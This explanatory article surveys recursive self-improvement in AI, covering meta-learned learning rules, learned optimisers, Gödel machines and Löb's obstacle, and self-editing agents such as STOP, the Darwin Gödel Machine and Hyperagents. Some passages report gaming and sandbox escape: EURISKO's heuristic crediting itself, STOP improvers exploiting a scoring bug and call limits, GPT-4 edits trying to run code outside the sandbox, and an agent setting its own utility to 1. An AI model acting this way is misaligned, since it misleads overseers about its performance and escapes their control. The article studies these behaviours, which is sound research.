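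The outer loop had used the same Atari games, so results on other games are better evidence that the learning rule is general. On ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, Disco57 beat the published methods it was compared with. It also came third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in the dungeon game NetHack. Learning from more varied environments produced a better rule, Disco103, which used ProcGen and a set of three-dimensional tasks as well as Atari. Disco103 did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark reported, including the survival game Crafter, where it reached human-level play.

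The Disco103 rule transfers less reliably to agents unlike those it learned from. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) applied it to small agents that read short lists of numbers instead of images and trained for 4 million steps, compared with lifetimes of 20 to 200 million steps for DiscoRL's agents. The rule beat DQN on two of six games and lost on the other four. On Breakout it averaged 1.55 points, against 9.18 for DQN and 1.42 for a rule with random weights.

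Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested the learning rule Disco103 on agents that learn alongside a partner, a setting its training had not included. In a short navigation task the team's score rose by 1.07, but the improvement came from the partner. When Luo and Li paired the trained agent with the partner's untrained version, the score was 0.12 lower than at the start. The rule did better in the cooking game Overcooked, where its agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 2.99 for agents using a standard hand-designed method.

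If better rules need more varied environments, people have to keep building environments unless a program can generate them. Gaspard tested generated environments, using 16 games whose rules and rewards came from random neural networks. The rule learned from them beat its untrained version on all 26 test games, so even random games were useful for training. But it stayed below DQN on all six games designed by people. The experiment used 225 million agent steps, while Disco57 needed about 34 billion, so it remains unclear whether the random games or the short training limited the rule's performance.

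### Learning without changing any weights

A network can also acquire a learning procedure without anyone setting up a second loop. Given the lines "2 → 7", "5 → 16" and "4 →", a language model will probably answer 13, because it infers the rule (multiply by three and add one) from the prompt. This is called in-context learning, with training on text as the outer loop and reading the prompt as the inner one.

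The inner loop works in the network's memory $h$, the internal activity it carries from one input to the next:

$$(h_{t+1}, y_t) = f_\theta(h_t, x_t)$$

The weights $\theta$ stay fixed, but what the network does with the next input depends on $h$, which earlier inputs have changed.

It may seem odd that fixed weights can carry out learning, but a calculation shows how. Suppose the task is to find $w$ in $y = wx$ from two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and then give $y$ for $x = 3$. Start from $w = 0$ and take one step of gradient descent on half the sum of squared errors. The gradient is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10, so with a step size of 0.2 the new $w$ is 2 and the answer is 6. Multiplying out the same calculation gives

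$$0.2 \times (2 \times 1 \times 3 \; + \; 4 \times 2 \times 3) = 6$$

The expression no longer contains $w$. Each term multiplies an earlier answer (2 or 4) by the product of the earlier $x$ and the new one. Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from earlier tokens, and a simplified attention layer computes this same expression. A layer whose fixed weights set up these multiplications therefore performs a step of gradient descent on whatever examples the prompt contains. Real language models are more complicated and may well learn from prompts in other ways too.

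The idea is older than language models. Ren and colleagues recount that in 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber described systems in which a slow network, trained by gradient descent, learns to program the "fast weights" of another network. Researchers later recognised one of these systems as an early relative of the transformer.

In-context learning can be quick and flexible, but what a model learns this way ordinarily doesn't last beyond the prompt, and the ability to learn in context still comes from training by gradient descent.

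### Why another loop does not solve the problem

In all the systems above, the outer loop stays fixed. An obvious remedy is to add a third loop that improves it, and the two-task example shows what this would achieve.

With $\gamma = 0.05$, each outer step closes 45% of the remaining distance to the best $\phi$. A third loop could learn $\gamma$. It would find 1/9, which takes $\phi$ from 0.1 to 5/9 in a single outer step. But the total error would still be 1/9, because no single step size suits both tasks. The third loop would also have its own step size, which someone would have to choose or a fourth loop would have to learn.

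To reduce the error below 1/9, the system needs a richer kind of rule. A rule that divides each gradient by the curvature (the rate at which the gradient changes) would use a step size of 1 on the first task and 1/2 on the second, and reach zero error on both in one step. A loop that only adjusts a step size cannot find this rule, no matter how many loops are added above it. A fixed outer loop therefore limits how fast the system finds a good rule and, through the choice of $\phi$, which rules it can find. Adding another level can relax these limits, but it also introduces new ones.

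Some feedback is possible even with a fixed outer loop. Every outer step runs the inner loop, so if a better rule reaches the same result in half as many inner steps, outer steps could take half as long. That would shorten the generation time, as Ord's theorem requires for singular growth. But VeLO's generation time increased. Once the optimiser could handle short training runs, its worst failures came on long ones, so the engineers raised the maximum length from 20,000 steps to 200,000. This greatly improved the optimiser but made meta-training considerably slower.

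The engineers were in effect the third loop, because they also changed the batch size, the learning rate and the mix of tasks while VeLO was training, and at one point went back to an earlier checkpoint.

### Networks that control all their own weights

Another answer to the regress is to put every level into one network. In 1987 Schmidhuber proposed using evolution to improve both solutions to a problem and the procedures that generate them. In 1993 he described a neural network that could change all of its own weights. Each weight has an address, and the network's outputs can select an address, read the weight there and write a new value. The network receives errors or rewards as inputs. Since the weights also determine how the network writes weights, one change can affect how it makes the next. In principle such a network can learn, learn how to learn, and so on, with no separate loop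 for each level.

A hand-made algorithm usually still supplies the self-referential network's initial weights. *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) shows that in this case an ordinary network with enough memory can compute everything the self-referential network can, because it can store the other network's weights in its memory $h$ and update them there. In that sense, an in-context learner can already learn to learn.

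Self-reference matters when no hand-made algorithm sets the weights, because any weight the network can't change itself would stay at its random starting value. Kirsch and Schmidhuber's method for this situation is called **fitness monotonic execution**.

1. Start a collection with one or more self-modifying networks whose weights are random.
2. Pick a network from the collection, with a higher chance for those that have earned more reward per step.
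3. Run it in the environment for a fixed number of steps, during which it acts and rewrites its own weights.
4. Add the resulting network to the collection and return to step 2.

All changes to the weights come from the networks themselves. Selection only determines which networks get more time to run, and therefore more chances to modify themselves.

For this to work, a network has to produce a change for every weight from far fewer outputs. A layer with 10 inputs and 20 outputs has 200 weights but only 30 activations. Kirsch and Schmidhuber multiply one list of numbers by another, pair by pair, so lists of 10 and 20 numbers give 200 changes. In simplified form, the update to the weight matrix $W$ is

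$$W \leftarrow W + \beta\,(v - \bar v) \otimes k$$

The network itself outputs the key $k$, a query $q$ and the learning rate $\beta$. The vector $\bar v$ is what $W$ currently returns for the key, $v$ is what it returns for the query, and $\otimes$ is the pairwise multiplication. The update moves what $W$ returns for the key towards what it returns for the query.

The baseline was hill climbing, which makes random changes to the weights and keeps the best result. The first task was a choice between two levers, one of which always gave a reward of 1 and the other 0. The self-modifying network found the right lever after about 40 rounds of modification and selection, no faster than hill climbing. When the rewards swapped at random intervals, it learned to switch levers, provided it received its reward as an input. On Cartpole, where a moving cart must keep a pole upright, it improved faster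 than hill climbing and eventually balanced the pole for about 100 steps.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber take the Cartpole result as a sign that selection favours good ways of self-modifying as well as good policies. They may be right, but the network's changes also have a particular structure from the start, which may suit the task better than random noise does. One could distinguish these explanations by giving early and late networks the same policy and comparing how much their next modifications improve it.

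People still chose the form of the update, the reward and the rule for selecting networks. Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether that selection rule is itself a minimal outer loop. The related success-story algorithm of 1997 also uses a fixed rule. It saves checkpoints and undoes self-modifications when average reward falls, so it follows a single history, whereas fitness monotonic execution keeps many. Hyperagents address the same regress in code by letting a program edit the part of itself that proposes edits.

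### Language models that write their own training data

A language model can influence its own weights by writing the text it trains on. SEAL, which Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues published in 2025, uses the two loops to teach a model to do this better. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", for example a list of statements that follow from the passage. The inner loop trains the model on those statements. The outer loop tests the updated model with questions about the passage, without showing it the passage, and trains the model to write more self-edits like the ones that led to better answers. Accuracy was 47.0%, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone, and slightly higher than with statements written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

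The same weights store the new knowledge and the skill of writing self-edits, so an update that improved this skill would carry over to later updates. But gradient descent still makes every change, and the test that scores the self-edits stays fixed. The model also gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones, which is a serious obstacle for a system meant to build on its own improvements.

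### Does a meta-learner get better at meta-learning?

A meta-learning system passes the strict test of recursion only if the learning rule it finds helps to find the next one. Learned optimisers are well suited to this test because they are neural networks designed to train neural networks.

In 2020, Metz and colleagues used a finished learned optimiser to train a new one from scratch and compared this with training by Adam. The learned optimiser did about as well as Adam for the first 10,000 outer steps, and then its results got worse. The team likened this self-training to the first time a compiler can compile itself, which is a fair comparison, though compiling itself doesn't make a compiler better.

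The best evidence comes from a follow-up, *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (2021), in which Metz, Freeman and colleagues started with ten learned optimisers with random weights and had them train one another. About every three hours, the system compared two of the ten on 100 tasks and kept the weights of the better one and the optimiser that was training it. Half the time it then switched to a different trainer from the population. At first the optimisers learned slowly or diverged, but after some days they were about as good as Adam with one learning rate for all tasks. Training sped up as they improved, and after ten days on a cluster of 500,000 processor cores they beat Adam even with its learning rate tuned separately for each task.

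This is real feedback, because the improved optimisers did the training that improved them further. It is harder to say how much this proves. Random optimisers can hardly train anything, so almost any progress would have made training faster. It matters more whether self-training was still faster than using the hand-made Adam once the optimisers had overtaken it, but one can't tell, because the paper reports no matching run with Adam as the outer optimiser. The final results also come from the same distribution of tasks that the optimisers trained on, and the optimisers' fixed design limits how good they could become.

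Later work did not build on this success. Metz also led VeLO, a much larger project, in which he and his colleagues found that learned optimisers tend to become unstable when they train other learned optimisers. They considered self-improving optimisers out of reach for now. In 2026, Huang and colleagues still used AdamW, a hand-made optimiser, in the outer loop, and Celo2 starts by imitating another, Muon.

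Further rounds of meta-learning don't reliably help either. Luo and Li continued the meta-training of Disco103 on tasks with partners. When the partner learned from the agents' shared experience, the revised rule did worse on new tasks. When the partner learned from separate experience, the revised rule scored 1.39 points higher with scripted partners. The outer loop was the same in both cases, so even this gain reflects an improved learning rule, not an improved method for finding one.

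Improvements would compound only if each generation of optimisers made the next improvement larger or made it require fewer resources, and none of these experiments measured that over several generations. Meta-learning has improved, though. VeLO used about 650,000 times as many chip-hours as Celo2, although the chips differ, and Celo2 works on larger models. Human researchers made that improvement by simplifying the rule and choosing better ways to train it.

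## Programs that rewrite themselves after a proof

The meta-learning systems described so far all have some part they cannot change, whether an outer loop, a selection rule or a test. Jürgen Schmidhuber's **Gödel machine** is a design for a program that may rewrite any of its own code if it first proves the rewrite worthwhile. The name honours the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves. In a survey, Ren and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, call the machine the theoretical ceiling of self-improvement.

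### A solver, a searcher and a switch

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, divides the starting program into two parts that share the computer's time. The solver interacts with the outside world and can use any ordinary method, such as reinforcement learning. The proof searcher looks for new code together with a proof that installing it would be beneficial.

The proofs start from axioms stored in the program. Besides the usual rules of arithmetic and probability, the axioms describe:

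- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the memory;
- the environment, or at least a set of probability distributions that it might follow;
- the rewards and costs, and the utility function that adds them up;
- the initial contents of the memory, including the program's own code.

The last item looks circular, but it is possible because a program can contain a routine that prints the program's full text.

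The usual utility function is the reward $r$ that the machine can expect from the present time $t$ until the end of its life at $T$:

$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

The searcher tries to prove a statement of one particular form, the target theorem:

$$u(\text{switch at time } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at time } t_1)$$

Not switching means continuing to run the present program, including its search for other rewrites. Once the searcher has proved such a statement, a short routine checks that $t_1$ has not already passed, waits until then, and transfers control to the new code. The proof must specify a time because the memory keeps changing during the search.

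### One rewrite, step by step

Suppose the machine earns one point for each list of 1,000 numbers that it sorts. A new list arrives every 20,000 steps, and the machine misses any list that arrives while it is still sorting. It has a billion steps left, so 50,000 more lists will arrive. To keep the arithmetic simple, only comparisons between two numbers count as sorting steps.

The solver uses selection sort, which finds the smallest number, then the smallest of the rest, and so on. This takes 999 + 998 + … + 1 = 499,500 comparisons. The proof searcher uses every other step, so sorting each list takes 999,000 steps. If the program never changed, it would earn about 1,000 points.

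1. The searcher writes a candidate program that uses merge sort, a method that sorts short lists and merges them into longer ones. It needs fewer than 9,000 comparisons for any list of 1,000 numbers. The candidate also deletes the proof searcher, which takes up time and earns nothing.
2. From the axioms and the candidate's code, the searcher proves that the new program would finish every list before the next one arrives. Installing it takes less than 20,000 steps, so the machine loses at most two lists by switching: the one it is working on and one that arrives during the installation. It will earn at least 49,998 points.
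3. The searcher works out the most that the machine could earn by waiting. Suppose it can prove, from its own code, that it will not complete another proof for at least a million steps. During that time 50 lists will arrive, and selection sort will finish two at most. No program can earn more than one point per list after that, so waiting will earn fewer than 49,960 points.
4. Together these two results prove the target theorem. The machine switches at $t_1$, and merge sort takes over.

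An engineer would only need to know that merge sort is better than selection sort, but the machine also needs step 3, because it must show that switching now is better than anything the present program might find later, including an even better rewrite.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem applies to any utility function one can write down formally. It states that if the axioms are consistent, any switch that follows a proof of the target theorem has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This is because the option of not switching already includes waiting for any alternative the searcher could produce later, so if one of them were worth waiting for, the target theorem would be false.

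This guarantee is weaker than "globally optimal" suggests, because it compares a rewrite only with what this searcher would go on to find, and a far better program may exist. It also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a provable rewrite. Nor is consistency enough, because consistent axioms can still be false. If the lists in the example change after a week to a kind that merge sort can't handle, the proof was valid but its axioms were wrong, and the machine has already deleted the part that could have found a replacement.

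The theorem removes the need for an endless series of loops, each improving the one below it. The new code can overwrite the searcher, the axioms and even the utility function, and a proof that the switch is worthwhile must account for every later change it makes possible. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the meta-levels into one. A Gödel machine might speed up its proof search or, with a life of 100 years, spend ten of them building faster hardware. In theory, this is the broadest of the three routes, and it can meet even the strict definition of recursion.

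A program that can rewrite its own goal might choose an easier one. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its utility to 1 permanently. The paper proves that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function. The target theorem requires both, so a Gödel machine rewarded for winning at chess would reject the change because it would then win fewer games. It would also keep any mistakes in its original goal.

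### Why it has stayed on paper

The search is extremely slow at first. Schmidhuber's searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and gives each program $w$ a share of time in proportion to a probability $P(w)$ fixed in advance. If $w$ needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the whole search takes roughly $1000/P(w)$ steps. If programs are strings of zeros and ones, and each extra digit halves the probability, a ten-digit program takes about a million steps to find and run. A 100-digit program takes about $10^{33}$ steps, or 40 million years on a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second. Schmidhuber proves that his search is slower than the best proof-writing program by only a constant factor, but that factor is $1/P(w)$. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but it would have to find the first proof at the original speed.

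This obstacle is smaller than it was in 2003, because language models can now write many proofs that a blind search would never find. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) concerns proofs about ordinary software in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Such tools can easily prove the facts about merge sort in the example.

Facts about the world are harder to prove. To prove that the digit classifier will read future pictures better with 64 neurons than with 32, the searcher would need axioms about which pictures people will show it, and nobody can supply them. Schmidhuber proposes adding axioms for probability and proving statements about expected reward. But *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that the agent must then assume prior probabilities for its possible environments, and that these are arbitrary, so its proofs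 about the world are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This objection seems right, and it removes much of the reason for requiring proof.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical certificate. The system tests each proposed change separately from the search that produced it, and limits the risk of error over the whole series of changes. It can still accept a harmful change or miss a good one, and gathering the evidence takes additional resources. The Darwin Gödel Machine also replaces proof with testing.

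Some good rewrites may have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of the relevant kind leaves some true statements unprovable. If one of these is the statement that a particular rewrite is an improvement, a Gödel machine has to ignore that rewrite. More generally, *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic test can accept every improvement and nothing else. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much without a proof either, but humans regularly adopt changes that worked when they tried them, even when they can't prove the changes useful.

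### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

The sorting example avoided another difficulty by deleting the proof searcher. If the new program kept it, its reward would depend on its later rewrites, and the original program would have to prove that none of them would do harm. The original could reason that the new program will make only rewrites it has proved useful, but that helps only if whatever the new program proves is true. If both programs use the same formal theory, the original has to prove within that theory that whatever the theory proves is true.

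A 1955 theorem by Martin Löb shows why it can't. Here $T$ is the theory and $\Box\varphi$ means "$T$ proves $\varphi$". Löb's theorem states that if $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ ("if I can prove $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true"), then $T$ proves $\varphi$. For example, $\varphi$ could be "pressing the red button is safe".

1. Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sentence $\psi$ that amounts to "if $T$ proves this sentence, the button is safe". In symbols, $T$ proves $\psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi)$.
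2. Suppose $T$ proves $\psi$. Then it also proves $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$. Since $T$ can check its own proofs, it proves $\Box\psi$ too, and therefore $\varphi$. $T$ can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi$.
3. Now let $T$ trust itself about the button, so that it proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. Combined with step 2, this gives $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$.
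4. By step 1, that is equivalent to $\psi$, so $T$ has proved $\psi$. It therefore proves $\Box\psi$, and by step 3 it proves $\varphi$: the button is safe.

The argument used no facts about the button, so a theory that trusts itself about every statement can prove every statement, including 0 = 1. A program that used such a theory could justify any successor. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) states that a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

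A program can still approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the axiom that everything $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ do the same for $T_1$, and so on. A program that uses $T_3$ can approve a successor that uses $T_2$, which can approve one that uses $T_1$. The next one uses $T_0$ and can't approve any successor this way. Starting with a stronger theory allows more generations, but each generation's theory is still weaker than the one before. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" for self-modifying AI in 2013.

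This makes proofs of usefulness hardest to find for the rewrites that matter most to recursive self-improvement, the ones that leave the program able to improve itself again. It does not contradict Schmidhuber's theorem, which covers only rewrites that the searcher proves useful.

### Ways round the obstacle

One partial answer is to trust a successor's proofs only up to a certain length. For any particular limit of $k$ symbols, $T$ can prove that "if $\varphi$ has a proof of at most $k$ symbols, then $\varphi$ is true" by checking every string up to that length. If one of them proves $\varphi$, then $T$ has proved $\varphi$ too, and if none does, the claim holds because its condition is false. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols, even a limit of ten symbols means checking about $10^{17}$ strings. A single argument for all large values of $k$ would avoid this work, but Löb's theorem has a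 version for proofs of limited length, restated in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), which says that if $T$ could prove the claim for all large $k$ at once, it could prove $\varphi$.

A program can also limit how far ahead it looks. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe one that simulates its own code for at most a fixed number of steps, evaluates the result and then edits the code. The program doesn't have to prove itself sound, but the simulation will miss damage that a rewrite does even one step after the simulation ends.

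Another approach replaces proof with probability. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradiction. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in the classic theorem that no consistent, sufficiently expressive theory can define its own truth. The system can know its own probabilities only approximately. If it assigns $\varphi$ a probability of 0.7, it can be certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, or within any narrower range around 0.7, but not that it is exactly 0.7. The result showed that such probabilities exist but gave no way to compute them. Researchers have since found computable methods by which a system learns to trust its own future beliefs, but the guarantees hold in the long run, with no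 useful deadline for any particular decision.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility has no incentive to modify itself. They sketch a proof that this holds for an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations at once, provided that its rewards depend only on what it does and not on how it thinks. But this agent never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict, which is the hard part of trusting a more capable successor.

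An agent that makes one choice at a time has to trust its later self, and the two can fail to coordinate. Suppose such an agent must press a button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for pressing one of each. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too. Demski and colleagues assume that such failures don't happen, an assumption they call bold and unjustifiable. Their results also concern only whether an agent keeps its present way of choosing, so they give no reason to expect it to improve.

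Other proposals change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that do not always know whether they know something. This limitation blocks step 2 of the argument above, in which $T$ recognises its own proof, but it is awkward for a machine designed to reason about its own code. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds a notion of "assertible" statements, which is weaker than truth. A system can then affirm that everything it proves is assertible, but its designers must be willing to let it act on that weaker assurance. The same paper mentions the simpler option of restricting which parts of its source code the machine may rewrite. But if the proof searcher is protected, the machine can no longer improve the way it finds improvements.

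## Agents that rewrite their own code and test the result

A program that cannot prove an edit useful can still make the edit and test the result. Douglas Lenat began building such a program, EURISKO, in the late 1970s. It stored its heuristics, or rules of thumb, in the same form as its other concepts, so some heuristics could create and change others. In 1981 it designed a fleet for a tournament of *Trillion Credit Squadron*, a game in which players spend a trillion credits on warships. The fleet won, and EURISKO won again the next year under changed rules. Lenat, who had reviewed and steered its work, claimed about 60% of the credit for the first win.

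After that, EURISKO stalled. One heuristic had earned a top rating by adding its own name to the list of creators for discoveries that other heuristics had made, an early case of a program raising its score without improving. Good edits were hard to find. In Lenat's previous program, which explored mathematics, changing a few lines of code slightly often produced another meaningful concept. EURISKO's heuristics took far more code, and most small changes to them produced nonsense. EURISKO also needed people to encode a lot of knowledge about each new subject, and Lenat moved on to Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand.

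Language models now supply much of what EURISKO lacked. They contain some knowledge of most subjects, and the edits they generate usually run and often make sense.

### The common loop

Recent systems start from a working agent, which consists of a frozen model and a scaffold of ordinary code. Each round then has four steps:

1. Choose a parent from the agents made so far.
2. Propose a change and write it into a copy of the parent's code.
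3. Run this child on a set of tasks and score it.
4. Make the child the next parent, store it in an archive, or discard it.

The process is recursive only if the children take over the editing in step 2.

An agent can improve a lot even when the program that edits it stays fixed. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Recuris, a system in which a fixed "meta-agent" reads the records of failed tasks and edits only the agent's memory. This memory consists of the agent's stored skills, its way of tracking goals, the rules for fetching a skill, and the checks that a goal is complete. The system keeps an edit if it fixes the tasks that prompted it and doesn't worsen results on a reserved set of tasks. On a benchmark of customer-service dialogues, this raised Claude Opus 5's success rate from 72.4% to 87.9%. Success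 rates rose in 35 of the 37 combinations of model and benchmark.

### An improver that improves itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built a very small system in which the editor does change. An improver $I$ is a program that takes a scoring function $u$, a first solution $s$ and a language model $L$, and returns a better solution:

$$s' = I(u, s, L)$$

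The first improver, written by people, asks the model for several improved versions of $s$ and returns the one with the highest score.

An improver's own score is the average score of the solutions it returns on a set of tasks $D$:

$$\hat u(I) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(u,s) \in D} u\big(I(u, s, L)\big)$$

If an improver starts from three programs that each score 0.50 and returns programs that score 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, its score is 0.70. But an improver is itself a piece of code with a score, so it can work on its own source:

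$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat u, I_{t-1}, L)$$

The improver from one round writes the improver for the next, which meets the strict definition of recursion.

The test task was to work out a hidden rule from noisy examples. Each example was a string of ten bits, labelled by whether an unknown subset of those bits contained an odd number of ones, and some labels were wrong. With GPT-4 as the model, the average score on new examples rose over the first few rounds. GPT-4 proposed improvers that used well-known search methods, such as keeping the best few attempts and developing each one further.

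With GPT-3.5, the average score fell. The first improver did better with GPT-3.5 (65%) than with GPT-4 (61%), but GPT-3.5 was poor at editing the improver. For example, it suggested randomly replacing bits of text in the code, which does little harm to a short solution but can ruin a longer program such as the improver. Only 12% of its runs gained three percentage points or more. A loop of this kind can also make the improver steadily worse, because a damaged improver makes the next edit too.

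The gains with GPT-4 carried over to other tasks. Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better improvers after four rounds and tested it on five new tasks. It outscored the original improver on all five, with 75.1% against 21.2% on 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, and 22.1% against 20.6% on a problem of assigning facilities to locations. These scores measure how well an improver improves other programs, and one that does this well isn't necessarily good at improving itself.

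The experiments also showed how easily such a program can exploit its acceptance test. One improved program returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the scoring code gave it an accuracy of more than 1,000%. When nothing enforced the limit on calls to the model, programs that exceeded the limit scored better, so the improver selected them. Of 10,000 edits that GPT-4 proposed, 0.42% included an attempt to run code outside the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. Adding a warning against this did not reduce the rate.

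### Why keep an archive

STOP keeps only its latest improver, so one bad edit can spoil everything that follows. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for programming tasks that keeps every agent that can still edit code. Any agent in this archive can become a parent, but those with higher scores and fewer working children are more likely to be chosen.

The first agent had a frozen model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and two tools: one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. In each round, the system analyses the chosen parent's logs and describes one new feature, which the parent adds to its own code, creating a child agent. The child first attempts ten tasks. If it does reasonably well, it attempts 50 more, and on one benchmark the best agents go on to 200.

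After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of SWE-bench tasks, which come from real problem reports about Python software. The first agent had solved 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The full-set score is the better guide to the agent's ability, because a score near 38% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky agents.

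Many of the edits were improvements a human engineer might have made. The best agents could view part of a file, replace a single passage, and make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. The original agent was deliberately simple, which left plenty of room for such changes. The changes also helped when the agent ran on other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of a SWE-bench sample and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its evolution.

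In one comparison, the original agent made all the edits, and the gains came early and then tapered off. In another, the system always continued from the latest working agent, and a poor edit made later progress harder. The archive avoids this problem because the search can return to earlier agents. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

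An agent's own score can be a poor predictor of how well its descendants will perform. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system that Ren and colleagues describe in their survey, therefore favours agents whose descendants perform well.

The first comparison suggests that the edited agents were better editors than the original. But the Darwin Gödel Machine scores its agents only on programming tasks and relies on the fact that editing an agent is also programming. A run takes about two weeks, and the frozen model limits how much any scaffold can improve an agent.

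### Making the editor part of the program

Walsh's distinction between doing a task and improving the learner matters again outside programming, because an agent that learns to write better poems does not thereby get better at rewriting its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also cannot edit the instructions for turning a parent agent's logs into a proposed feature. People wrote those instructions with programming in mind.

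*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions but keeps the archive. The system combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits agents, in a single program called a hyperagent. The meta agent can edit any part of this program, including itself.

The first hyperagent was basic. Its task agent called a model once and returned the answer. Its meta agent received the location of the code, past results, the number of rounds left and the instruction "Modify any part of the codebase". The main experiment ran for 100 rounds and used two kinds of task at once.

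In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robotics reward design, the agent writes a reward function, a simulated four-legged robot trains on it, and the agent's score depends on what the robot learns to do. During evolution, the agent had to write rewards that made the robot walk forward. In the final test, the reward had to make the robot raise its body as high as possible, a task the agent had never seen.

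The table gives the median test score over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| System | Paper review | Robotics reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
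| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by people | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing hand-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 on paper review overstates how much the agent's judgement improved. The first agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format, so part of the early gain came from fixing the format. One evolved agent accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, which shows that an agent can score about 0.5 with valid answers and no judgement. The improvement in judgement is therefore roughly the rise from 0.5 to 0.71.

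On robotics, the gain in score over the hand-made reward is small, but the robot behaves differently. The hand-made function rewards height directly, so the robot learns to stand as tall as it can. Jumping gets it higher, but it has to crouch first, which a direct reward for height discourages. Hyperagents almost always produced rewards that made the robot jump.

The fixed meta agent did significantly worse on both tasks, so letting the editor rewrite itself helped. But that fixed editor was the basic one, with a one-line instruction. Hyperagents had higher medians than the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to these tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. Recuris also does well with a carefully designed fixed editor. The experiment therefore shows that a poor editor can turn itself into a decent one, which saves people the work of designing it, but not that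 a self-rewriting editor overtakes a good fixed one.

On programming, the task the Darwin Gödel Machine was designed for, Hyperagents' score on the full Polyglot set rose from 0.084 to 0.267. This gain was similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's but started from a lower score.

The meta agents added tools for their own work. One wrote a performance tracker that recorded every generation's scores and calculated whether they were rising. They also added a memory file for conclusions and plans. In one entry, a meta agent noted that generation 55 judged papers most accurately but was too harsh, while generation 64 was better balanced, and proposed combining the two. According to a later entry, generation 66 had overcorrected and accepted 94% of papers. The next edit set explicit criteria for rejection.

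### Measuring skill at improving

Higher task scores are indirect evidence that the meta agent has improved. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure its skill separately, with a quantity they call **improvement@k**, or imp@k. Take a meta agent $M$ and a task agent $A$. Hold $M$ fixed and let it produce up to $k$ new task agents, starting from $A$ and building on the results. Choose the best one, $A^*$, by its score on a validation set, and compare it with $A$ on separate test tasks:

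$$\text{imp@}k = S(A^*) - S(A)$$

Here $S$ is the test score. Because $M$ can't change during the test, the result depends on how good an editor it already is.

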